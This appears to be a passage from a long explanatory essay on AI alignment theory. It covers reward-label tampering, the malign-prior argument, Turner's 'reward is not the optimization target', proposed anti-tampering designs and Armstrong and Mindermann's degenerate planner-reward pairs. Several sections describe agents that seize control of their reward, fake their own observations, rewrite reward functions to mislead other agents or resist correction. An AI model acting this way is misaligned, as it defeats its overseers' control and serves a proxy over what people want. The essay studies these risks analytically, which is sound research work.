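Four tests yield 26.5 bits, which is not quite enough, but five yield 33.1 bits and put the intended hypothesis ahead by about nine to one. All five labels will be correct about 95% of the time. A wrong label subtracts 6.6 bits, so if there is one mistake, the engineers need seven tests instead of five. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the lead they have to reverse, so a lead of 50,000 bits would take about 7,500 tests.

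This works because the log hypothesis makes wrong predictions. The hypothesis "reward is the final label as recorded" makes none, because it matches whatever label the engineers store after the interview. Suppose this hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the intended one, and the learner scores each hypothesis by how well it reproduces the labels.

| Correct final labels so far | Log against intended | Final label against intended |
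|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 billion to 1 | 1.05 million to 1 |
| 1 | 10.8 million to 1 | 1.06 million to 1 |
| 3 | 1,107 to 1 | 1.08 million to 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 8.9 | 1.10 million to 1 |

The final-label hypothesis gains slightly on the intended hypothesis with every correct label, because it gives that label a probability of 1, while the intended hypothesis gives it 0.99. When the engineers make a mistake, the final-label hypothesis gains 6.6 bits. With 1% of labels wrong, the average gain is about 0.08 bits per label, so even if the intended hypothesis had started out 30 bits shorter, it would lose its lead after about 370 labels.

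A learner can avoid this penalty by treating labels as evidence about what Alice wanted and separately modeling how the engineers produce them. For example, it might assume that they interview her and get it right 99% of the time. But a learner that takes reward to be the final label can use the same model to predict the labels. Each label is then equally likely under either hypothesis, so no label changes the odds between them.

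More checking doesn't solve the problem either, because if a second team reviews the interviews and corrects the mistakes, its verdict becomes the final label. Better checks bring the label closer to the truth, so an agent that pursues the label does less harm under normal conditions. But they can't give the agent a reason to care about the truth when it can change the label.

One of Cohen's interviewers suggests staging some tampering during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent would need some signal for this, such as a button that people press to cancel a reward. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is a little longer and fits the new data perfectly. Cohen thinks that enough exceptions like this might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that an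 agent would ignore it, and he would like people to investigate. But each exception lengthens the hypothesis only once, so a thousand cancelled rewards add no more length than ten if the same rule covers them all.

### Records from other universes

A short pointer may lead to a record outside Alice's world. Solomonoff's prior gives weight to every program that reproduces the learner's data, and some short programs run an entire universe and print whatever appears at one place in it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) presents an argument by Christiano about such programs. Very simple laws can produce rich outcomes, as in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules, so intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes. If they work out which place a program takes its output from, they can write there. They could copy the data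 of a learner whose decisions matter to them, then depart from it when a false prediction would serve their purposes. Until then, no evidence counts against their version. The prior also favors their version from the start if their universe and the address of their record take fewer bits to specify than our universe and the address of the learner's camera. Critics reply that beings who don't know how to affect the output can only guess, and that their guesses would be no better than the prior's own odds. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), takes the argument more seriously than before because Solomonoff's prior ignores that any predictor is part of the universe it predicts, but he still has many reservations. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the reasoning hardly depends on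 Solomonoff's prior and that a more general argument can replace it.

### Does reward become the goal?

Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that tries to find out where its reward comes from and then tries to get more of it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training on reward does not generally produce such an agent. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

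In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the press, such as those for recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button changes its behaviour and considers pressing the button itself. But it has learned to make decisions that get trash into cans. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, which would leave more trash on the floor, so it decides not to.

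Turner answers the obvious objection, that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, by saying that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. This is the same ambiguity as in Alice's ratings, and Turner argues that nothing singles out the reward signal as what the agent will learn to seek. A simplicity prior could single it out, if training had one and the signal was the shortest thing to specify.

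Turner accepts that the idealised agent AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training comes closer to AIXI as it improves. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of having it plan with a learned model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen it.

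In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says that part of the disagreement is about words. When he says that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, others would say that it just wants to win, and both describe a program with an enormous bias towards the distal model. His main reply uses the video games again. An agent that has to learn new tasks as they come up must treat some observation as evidence about what to do, such as a score or a person saying "perfect, that's great", and the agent can interfere with the physical cause of that observation. Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor guide, because it is slow and responds only to what actually happens, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could predict sperm banks and adjust the agent to them in advance.

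Critics of the paper have also argued that an agent can investigate reward without taking its goals from it. A monk may believe that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because he knows it would change what he cares about. Someone can play a video game for a high score and have no interest in getting one by cheating. Cohen answers that an agent's deeper reasons are irrelevant if it learns what counts as success from the rewards it sees and then pursues success. That holds only as long as agents with different reasons behave alike, and a player who won't cheat behaves differently from one who will when cheating becomes possible.

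So the dispute is largely about whether a capable agent keeps revising its goal in response to new rewards. If it does, the final-label hypothesis remains a risk for as long as the agent learns. An agent whose goal has settled may resist tampering, but it will also resist correction if the goal is wrong.

### Designs that remove the incentive

Several designs try to break one of the six assumptions. A myopic agent cares only about reward in a short period, such as the next hour, so it has little to gain from a test that uses up much of that hour and no time to take over the world. Cohen notes that it might still break the clock that ends the hour. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible hypothesis predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. Cohen would most like developers to stick to imitation learning, in which a system predicts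 what a person would do and does it, because no person has ever taken over the world.

A quantiliser lies between imitation and maximisation. It imitates a person on the condition that the result is unusually good, for example among the best trillionth of what that person would do. This keeps it close to human behaviour if the imitation is exact. But a good predictor facing a new situation might give a bizarre plan a probability of one in a million because it can't rule the plan out. A one-in-a-trillion quantiliser can then choose that plan, which effectively makes it a maximiser.

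Everitt and colleagues tested agents in a gridworld of rocks and diamonds, and the one that ignored future changes to its reward numbers left the tiles alone. They show that this design removes the incentive to tamper if the reward function scores only states of the world and has no direct effect on the world. The second condition can fail if other agents can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

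An agent that leaves the tiles alone can still give its reward function false observations. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It sees four squares at a time, and it gets the most reward by covering all four with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The function could, for instance, give reward only if the agent takes one step up, takes one step right and then stops, which is the correct solution. Everitt and colleagues admit that anyone who could write such a function could usually program the behaviour directly.

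Another remedy, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that remembers taping a picture to its lens doesn't believe there is a diamond behind the picture. But the reward function has to read the agent's internal representation, which may change as the agent learns. If (0.9, 0.1) stands for 90% confidence in a diamond today and 90% confidence in a rock after retraining, the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

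Two further designs address the gap between a record and what it records. A counterfactual agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Tampering can't change the result, because the safe policy doesn't tamper. For the same reason, the agent never gets evidence that distinguishes the box hypothesis from the camera hypothesis. Cohen thinks it would pursue a weighted average of the two, guarding a sheet of paper marked 1 while improving the world. That could work if the agent can do both. But if the camera hypothesis keeps a 30-bit lead and the two aims compete for the same energy, the agent will give up almost any improvement to the world for a tiny gain in the paper's safety.

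A direct learning agent tries to maximise the reward function people intend and treats everything they tell it as evidence about that function. If it knows that the user in the gridworld is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. Under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, its only reason to influence the user's data is to make the data more informative. That is usually welcome, though it could lead the agent to interrogate someone by force.

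One of those assumptions is that rewards do not depend on the data people provide. This excludes "reward is the final label as recorded" before learning begins. The agent also needs a rule for how likely people are to provide each piece of data, given what they want. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule by comparing the data with that reward. One proposal derives the rule from the assumption that people act roughly rationally to get what they want. An agent using that rule would misread any data it had corrupted, and it could also misread Alice's stop at the donut store.

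## Can a simplicity prior separate what people want from how they plan?

Suppose Alice wants to go running on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday evening, but runs only on Monday and watches television on the other two. A learner that sees only her behaviour might conclude that she likes running but was too tired after a hard day at work, that she did exactly what she wanted every evening, or that she hates running and does what she hates on Mondays. A learner with a simplicity prior would choose between these accounts by their length. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, the first version of their paper on Occam's razor, argue that length won't lead it to the sensible account.

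### A world without rewards

Their model starts with a world that contains no rewards. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and a rule for how likely each next state is after each action. In Alice's case, the states are the three evenings, the actions are running and watching television, and each evening leads to the next whatever she does. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Two actions and three states allow 2³ = 8 policies, and Alice's policy π is (run, TV, TV).

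The learner knows the whole policy from the start, including what Alice would do in situations that never come up, so any remaining uncertainty isn't due to a lack of data. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that Alice always does the same thing in the same state. This rules out learning on her part, but they note that the results also hold for people who learn or act at random.

The learner must find a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π. Such a pair is *compatible* with the policy. The difficulty is that the planner must give a policy for every possible reward function. It therefore specifies what Alice would have done if she had wanted something else, which nobody can observe by watching her.

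### Any reward fits some planner

**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p map every reward function to π. Then it maps R to π.

This planner describes a person whose behaviour doesn't depend on what she wants. A learner with no opinion about planners has no reason to exclude it, and excluding it would help little, because many other planners also map R to π. Suppose the learner considers a finite list of reward functions, regards every planner as equally likely, and assumes that a person's planner doesn't depend on her reward function. A planner assigns one of the eight policies to each reward function on the list. Whatever R is, exactly one planner in eight assigns it Alice's policy, (run, TV, TV). That policy therefore has a probability of 1/8 under every reward function, so observing it leaves the odds among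 them unchanged.

Behaviour does restrict planners slightly. A planner that produces television every evening under every reward function can't be Alice's, because she ran on Monday. It also restricts which planners can be paired with which reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann find this pattern in the work of Evans and colleagues on the donut store. Their program included only six planners, none of which systematically chose the worst option. Even so, some of its conclusions took the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or she fails to foresee her own impatience". An agent who chooses almost at random behaves much like one who barely prefers one restaurant to another, so the data narrowed down the combinations of planner and reward function without determining either one.

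Knowing how a person works inside doesn't necessarily reveal what they want, either. Armstrong imagines an agent whose complete algorithm is to keep pressing a left-hand button, switch to the right-hand button if an outsider presses a third button, and switch back if the outsider presses it again. This algorithm fits three accounts of what the agent wants, and they imply different actions for an assistant that can reach the third button. If the agent wants to press the left button, the third button works like coercive brain surgery, and the assistant should leave it alone. If the agent wants to press the right button, the third button frees it from a constraint, and the assistant should press it once. The third button might instead change which of the other two the agent enjoys pressing, so that the agent is always perfectly rational. The assistant then has no reason either to press it or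 to leave it alone.

### How much an assistant can lose

An assistant that guesses the wrong reward function may serve Alice badly. The *regret* of a policy π under a reward function R is V\*(R) − V(π, R), where V(π, R) is the policy's expected total reward and V\*(R) is the highest expected total reward of any policy. The worst-case regret of π is its largest regret under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible in that world.

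The proof compares each R with its negative. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the total, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). The regrets of π under R and under −R therefore add up to

V\*(R) − V(π, R) + V\*(−R) − V(π, −R) = V\*(R) + V\*(−R).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on π, so whatever the assistant does, its regret under R or under −R is at least half of this sum. The best policy under −R is the worst under R, so the sum equals the gap between the best and worst policies under R. For some R, this gap is the largest regret possible. By Theorem 1, both R and −R are compatible with everything Alice does, so watching her can't improve the guarantee.

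In the world of three evenings, the largest possible regret is 6, for someone who could have received 1 every evening and received −1 instead. An assistant that follows a fixed plan risks a regret of 6, because some reward function gives −1 to every choice in the plan. An assistant that tosses a coin each evening has an expected regret of at most 3. So if the assistant makes no assumptions about Alice's planner, tossing a coin gives a better worst-case guarantee than any fixed plan it could derive from her behaviour.

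*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) contains a very similar theorem. Its agent sees rewards that may be corrupt, as when a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it full reward. Every true reward function R with values between 0 and 1 has a mirror image, 1 − R, that produces exactly the same observations under a mirrored form of corruption. The robot might decide the shower reward is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but it has no evidence that the cake reward isn't the corrupt one. One reviewer of the draft Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to the NIPS machine learning conference in 2018 thought they had done little more than transfer this theorem to a new setting, and considered the result about simplicity the paper's main contribution.

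### Ambiguities that more environments can resolve

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that behaviour leaves the reward function uncertain, even when the planner is perfect. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish representational from experimental ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is mostly about units. A rational agent will make the same choices in every environment whether four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it doesn't matter which set is correct. Experimental ambiguity arises when the learner has seen too little. Alice may walk through the park because she likes it or because the cafe is on the other side, and closing the park for a day would help to show which. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose environments freely needs only a small number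 to remove experimental ambiguity.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from moving reward between one step and the next. Let h assign any number to each state, and let β be the discount factor. Then the reward function

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

leads to the same policy as r. Suppose β is 0.9 and h is 10 at the door of the cafe and 0 elsewhere. The step that takes Alice to the door earns an extra 9, and whatever she does at the door costs an extra 10. That cost comes one step later, so it counts as 9 when she takes the first step, and the two changes cancel. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour alone can identify a reward function only up to changes of this kind.

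Another environment can expose the difference. If roadworks divert Alice away from the door half the time, the step towards it still earns the extra 9 under r_h, but the penalty that follows now averages only 4.5, so r_h gives her a new reason to take that step that the original reward function doesn't. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward function up to a constant, provided the agent follows a known rule that makes better actions more probable but never certain.

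For planners that follow such a rule, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a trivial reward estimate that always fits. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. If Alice runs on 80% of her free evenings and watches television on the rest, running earns ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and television earns ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. The rule turns these rewards back into 80% and 20%, reproducing her behaviour perfectly. But the estimate absorbs each action's future consequences into its immediate reward, so it can give wrong predictions when those consequences change.

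All of these remedies depend on knowing the planner. When the planner is unknown, observing Alice in more environments only adds to the behaviour that a pair must reproduce. If we treat a description of the environment as part of the state, a single policy covers what she does in every environment, and Theorem 1 applies to that policy. If Alice takes another street to the cafe when the park is closed, she may want the cafe, or she may be following a habit unrelated to what she wants.

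### Three cheap ways to explain anything

Theorem 1 would matter less if the strange pairs were all complicated, because a simplicity prior would give them very little weight. Learning theorists often avoid such results, known as "no free lunch" theorems, by assuming that simple hypotheses are more probable. But Armstrong and Mindermann found three strange pairs that are simple. They call them *degenerate*, because each puts all the information about a person's behaviour in one place and leaves nothing to interpret.

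The first combines the *indifferent planner* p_π, from the proof of Theorem 1, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. This planner produces π whatever the reward. On this account, Alice wants nothing and just behaves as she does.

The second combines a *greedy planner* with a reward for doing whatever the policy does. The greedy planner, p_g, picks in each state the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function, R_π, gives 1 to the action that π would take and 0 to every other action. On this account, Alice is perfectly rational and wanted to run on Monday and watch television on Tuesday and Wednesday.

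The third is the second with both parts negated. The negative of a planner is the planner that does what the original would do under the opposite reward, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). The greedy planner's negative therefore picks the action with the lowest reward. Applied to −R_π, it gives

(−p_g)(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

Here Alice does the opposite of what she wants every evening, and she never makes a mistake about what would be worst.

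### Why these pairs are close to the shortest

If a learner has any compatible pair, it can build the degenerate ones with a few basic operations:

1. Run the planner on the reward function to get the policy π.
2. Turn π into the indifferent planner p_π, which ignores its input.
3. Turn π into the reward function R_π, which checks whether an action matches π.
4. Attach the zero reward function to p_π.
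5. Attach the greedy planner to R_π.
6. Negate both the planner and the reward function.

Operations 1, 2 and 4 in sequence produce the first degenerate pair. Operations 1, 3 and 5 produce the second, and adding operation 6 produces the third. Operation 6 also works alone on any pair.

None of these operations depends on facts about Alice, so each takes a short, fixed piece of code in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, needs a loop over the actions that keeps the best one found so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if neither negation alone nor any of the three sequences increases the description length of a pair by more than c bits. Their extreme case, the language with a one-symbol program for the intended account, fails this test for any modest c.

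**Proposition 7.** In a c-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair compatible with π.

*Proof.* Each sequence of operations turns the shortest compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs and adds at most c bits, because the language is c-reasonable.

The proposition holds because running the planner on the reward function outputs the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than π. The degenerate pairs contain π and very little else. A pair that distinguishes Alice's wants from her mistakes must also specify which are which.

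Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, put this in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A pair determines the policy, but the policy doesn't determine the pair, so the uncertainty about the pair is greater:

H(R, p) > H(π).

If Alice's eight policies were equally likely, the uncertainty about her policy would be 3 bits. If two equally likely pairs went with each policy, the uncertainty about the pair would be 4 bits. Observing her behaviour would remove 3 of those bits, and Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions to remove the last one.

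The size of c matters a great deal because, under a simplicity prior, a small difference in length makes a large difference in probability. Suppose c is 400 bits, or 50 characters of code, and the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits. A degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,400 bits, but if it were the full 400 bits longer, the shortest pair would be 2^400 times more likely. Proposition 7 therefore doesn't guarantee that a degenerate pair gets most of the probability, though it does guarantee that any pair more than c bits longer than the shortest one is also longer than all three degenerate pairs. The same NIPS reviewer complained that the draft gave no upper limit for its constant, and that a vast number of pairs could count as "among the simplest" if the constant was large. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold.

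Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the result similarly in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that a learner that infers the planner and the reward function together from a single stream of data, with a bias towards joint simplicity, will always face degenerate solutions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who introduced Armstrong's informal version of the proof on the Alignment Forum, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it suggestive but not conclusive about the other methods machine learning uses to keep models simple.

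### A reward function and its negative

The sensible account can also be negated. Let Ṙ be the reward function we want the learner to find, and ṗ the planner that goes with it. In Alice's case, Ṙ gives 1 for running and 0 for television every evening. The planner ṗ picks the activity with the higher reward on Monday, and television on Tuesday and Wednesday, when work has tired her out.

**Proposition 8.** In a c-reasonable language, the description lengths of (ṗ, Ṙ) and (−ṗ, −Ṙ) differ by at most c bits, and both pairs produce the same policy.

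*Proof.* By definition, (−ṗ)(−Ṙ) = ṗ(Ṙ) = π, so the negated pair is compatible. Negation adds at most c bits to the length of any pair. Negating the negated pair restores the original, so the original is at most c bits longer than the negated pair.

The negated pair describes an Alice who hates running. On Monday she picks the worse activity, running, and on the other two evenings she is too tired to do anything but sit on the sofa. People would find this account absurd, but it takes only two extra minus signs to write down.

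Even two minus signs make a program longer. If they add ten bits, the prior favours the sensible pair over its negative by about a thousand to one, and no observation of Alice will change those odds. But the sensible pair may not be the one without the minus signs. A programmer could instead describe people as minimising losses, and in some languages the code for choosing the smallest number is shorter than the code for choosing the largest. The negated pair could then be the shorter one. So the learner might get the sign right only because of how someone designed the language.

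### Alice's three evenings

The pairs all predict the same behaviour, but they lead an assistant to do different things. Suppose an assistant can decide how Alice spends the three evenings, and it maximises the reward function from the pair it has accepted. Alice actually wants to run every evening, so we can measure the assistant's regret by the number of runs she misses.

| Pair | Reward on Monday (run, TV) | Reward on Tuesday and Wednesday (run, TV) | What the assistant arranges | Runs missed |
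|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended: (ṗ, Ṙ) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Run, run, run | 0 of 3 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward: (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything | 0 to 3 |
| Greedy planner, policy-copying reward: (p_g, R_π) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Run, TV, TV | 2 of 3 |
| Negated greedy planner, negated copying reward: (−p_g, −R_π) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | TV, run, run | 1 of 3 |
| Negated intended pair: (−ṗ, −Ṙ) | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | TV, TV, TV | 3 of 3 |

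With the policy-copying reward, the assistant reproduces Alice's week, including both evenings she regrets, so she gains nothing from its ability to plan better than she does. With the negated intended reward, the assistant also prevents the one run she managed.

The negated copying reward does well here only because Alice usually fails to do what she wants. An assistant that reverses everything she does will correct two mistakes and spoil one success. If she had run on two evenings out of three, that assistant would have missed two runs, and the policy-copying assistant would have missed only one.

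The pairs also differ in how irrational they make Alice. Under the policy-copying reward, she earned the highest possible score. Under the negated copying reward, she lost 1 point every evening. Under the intended reward, she lost 2 points in total, both on evenings when she was tired. Only the intended pair gives the assistant a useful reason to help her on those evenings.

This example is too small for a useful comparison of description lengths. Listing Alice's policy takes 3 bits, far less than the code for a greedy planner, so the constant c would outweigh any difference between the pairs. Propositions 7 and 8 become informative when the policy covers what a person would do in every situation and its description is much longer than the code for the basic operations.

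### Charging for computing time

The greedy planner works inefficiently when it is combined with R_π. To find the best action, it has to compute the reward for each one, and each computation runs the whole policy again. A prior that penalises computing time might therefore rule this pair out. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. For a program for p, a program for R, and the time t that it takes to run the first on the second, these are

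Kt = length of p + length of R + log t

KT = length of p + length of R + t,

in each case for whichever programs make the total smallest. Kt resembles the speed prior.

Neither measure penalizes the indifferent planner much, because it ignores the reward function and so takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy planner can be penalized more, because it runs the policy once for each possible action. With 1,000 actions, this adds only about 10 bits to Kt, but if one run takes a million steps, it adds 999 million to KT.

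Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this extra computation by letting the planner read the reward function's source code. The code for R_π runs the policy, compares its output with the proposed action, and returns 1 if they match. A modified greedy planner first checks whether the code has this form. If it does, the planner runs the policy once and outputs the result. Otherwise, it proceeds as usual. The modified planner always makes the same choices as the original, its code is only slightly longer, and it needs little more time than the policy. The same method works for the negated version. Armstrong and Mindermann state in Proposition 10 that the three pairs remain close to the minimum under both measures, but they only sketch the proof. For the two greedy pairs, the result also requires that planners can take source code as input, which the original definition of a planner didn't allow.

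Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, as some people have suggested, still allows a degenerate pair, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be and the zero reward function is as simple as a reward function can be. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could split the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair for each. For instance, it could describe Alice as wanting nothing on Monday and running anyway, then greedily following a reward for watching television on Tuesday and Wednesday. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that such a mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets this requirement, but they see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler.

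The proofs of Theorem 1 and the regret bound don't require any assumption about simplicity. Propositions 7 and 8 are proved for c-reasonable languages, and the argument that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c is that the operations seem to need little code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They support this with informal arguments about how much information human judgements of rationality contain.

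## Could the intended account of a person still be the simplest one?

A simplicity prior misleads a learner only if the sensible planner-reward pair is clearly longer than the shortest one. The degenerate pairs, which put all the information about a person's behaviour into either the planner or the reward function, are certain to be short, but the sensible pair could be shorter still. In Conjecture 9, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a sensible pair for a human policy is not close to the minimum length in an ordinary programming language. They give three arguments for this but no proof.

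### Why the intended pair might be long

One argument is that human bias is complicated. Psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases, and people also forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs. Alice's planner has to include her impatience at the door of the donut store, her tiredness after work and what triggers each.

Judgements about rationality are also contingent. Suppose Alice offers €10 more for a box of chocolates because the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60, and €10 more for a different box because it tastes better. Most people would call the first a mistake, known as the anchoring bias, and the second a preference. Her behaviour shows only that something raised her offer in each case. A sensible pair has to attribute the number's effect to the planner and the taste's effect to the reward function, and it can do so only if it somehow contains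 the human judgement that separates them.

The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes, and nobody has found one.

An early draft by Armstrong and Mindermann tried to make the case formally. It defines a bias function, which compares the reward for what a person does in each state with the best immediate reward available there:

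B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max over a of R(s, a).

In the week when Alice wants to run every evening but runs only on Monday, B is 0, −1 and −1 under the intended pair. It is 0 every evening under the indifferent and greedy planners, and −1 every evening under the negated greedy planner. B is therefore constant for the degenerate pairs, however complicated the policy is.

Suppose each basic operation, such as computing B from a pair, adds at most C bits to a description. The draft assumes that describing the policy and the intended bias function together takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone. The intended pair yields both, so it is more than 4C bits longer than the policy. The three degenerate pairs are each at most 4C bits longer than the policy, so the intended pair is longer than any of them.

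A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission called this a strong assumption without justification, and thought they had chosen the 5 to make the proof work. The reviewer later found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. Still, the theorem mostly assumes what the conjecture claims, because the dispute is about how many bits the bias function adds. Some of the detail in B also comes from good planning rather than bias. When Beth takes the long way to the cafe, for example, she passes up an immediate reward without making a mistake.

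### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

In 2019, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments don't give good reasons to reject the opposite view, which he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. This hypothesis says that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. Kokotajlo doesn't believe it himself.

The hypothesis is consistent with everything they prove about degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair contains a program for the policy. If the shortest such program runs Alice's real planner on her real reward function, then every degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus some extra code. For example, if the intended pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra code takes 30, the degenerate pair takes 1,000,030. A learner that tries programs from shortest to longest will find the intended pair first.

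For some agents, the hypothesis is probably true. A list of a perfect chess player's moves in every legal position would be astronomically long. But a program that states the rules, gives a win a reward of 1 and searches for the best move fits on a few pages. That program is a sensible planner-reward pair, and nobody knows a much shorter way to generate the same moves. So whether the hypothesis holds for people depends on how they produce their behaviour.

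Kokotajlo has doubts about this. He expects the simplest generator of a person's behaviour to have many components, none of them labelled "planner" or "reward". People would then have to debate which components an AI should serve and which it should improve on, and he thinks the debate might be impossible to settle. Another participant in the discussion said he would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behaviour.

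But the argument from intricacy still fails. Human behaviour comes from a huge network of neurons in a very varied environment, so any program for it will be long, and the intended pair can be very long and still be the shortest.

### Laws, starting conditions and invisible angels

Kokotajlo also argues that the case against Occam's razor proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L and starting conditions C, with L(C) = E. This division also has degenerate versions. One has empty starting conditions and a law that outputs E. Another puts all of E into the starting conditions and has a law that leaves them unchanged. Both can use the shortest program for E, so both are close to the minimum length. Physicists have also searched for centuries without finding a complete theory. If short degenerate accounts and a long search were enough to discredit the razor,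 they would discredit it in physics, where most people trust it.

Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, and that the corresponding task with people is to learn their policy, for which Occam's razor may be good enough. Physicists could finish their work if they had unlimited data and reasoning power, but someone who knew everything Alice would ever do would still have to decide what she wanted.

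Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose someone asks whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. A learner that accepted the law "E happens" would change the starting conditions, find that E happens anyway, and conclude that posting the codes would have been harmless.

Someone else in the discussion pointed out a difference between laws of physics and planners that this answer doesn't remove. A law of physics maps one state of the world to the next, so a single history contains a vast number of examples of the same law acting on different inputs. A planner maps a reward function to a whole policy, and a learner that watches Alice sees only one policy and no reward functions. To see her planner act on other inputs, the learner would have to observe an Alice who wanted different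 things.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong gives another reason to treat the two cases differently. Suppose tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. We would reject the angels by Occam's razor, but an engineer who believed in them would build the same satellites, because both theories make the same predictions. Only someone who cared about the angels' welfare would have a reason to act differently.

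Accounts of what a person wants aren't interchangeable in this way. A commenter on the essay imagines two learners watching a man who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. One concludes that he would rather not drink coffee but drinks it out of weakness. The other concludes that he wants heroin, since he would seek it out after trying it, and that he is mistaken to abstain. Both can predict everything he does, but an AI acting on the first account would help him give up coffee, while one acting on the second would bring him heroin.

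### Does knowing the mistakes cost extra bits?

Armstrong's main reply to the hypothesis, stated briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, is that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy.

Kokotajlo objected that containing more information doesn't make something longer. The phrase "a million nines" is far shorter than the number it stands for, yet it also shows how to spell "million". Similarly, the shortest program for Alice's policy might reveal her biases without being any longer. Every compatible pair, including the degenerate ones, contains more information than the policy, and Armstrong agreed that the extra information might take only a few symbols.

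He then offered an analogy with compressed files. Suppose two files are compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and the second into the same picture and an extra, detailed one. The second file must be larger unless the extra picture follows from the shared one. The shared picture stands for the policy, the blank page for the trivial bias function of a degenerate pair, and the extra picture for the full list of Alice's mistakes.

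Kokotajlo replied that this assumes his hypothesis is false. If it is true, the list of mistakes follows from the shortest program for the policy, and the second file is hardly larger than the first. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy. But he thought that anyone who claimed there was one should support the claim, and that the failure to find one was evidence against it.

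A theorem in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* makes the disagreement precise. Let x\* be the shortest program for x. Then, up to a constant,

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x\*),

where K(y | x\*) is the number of bits needed to produce y for someone who already has x\*. Since a pair determines its policy, this gives

K(intended pair) = K(π) + K(intended pair | π\*),

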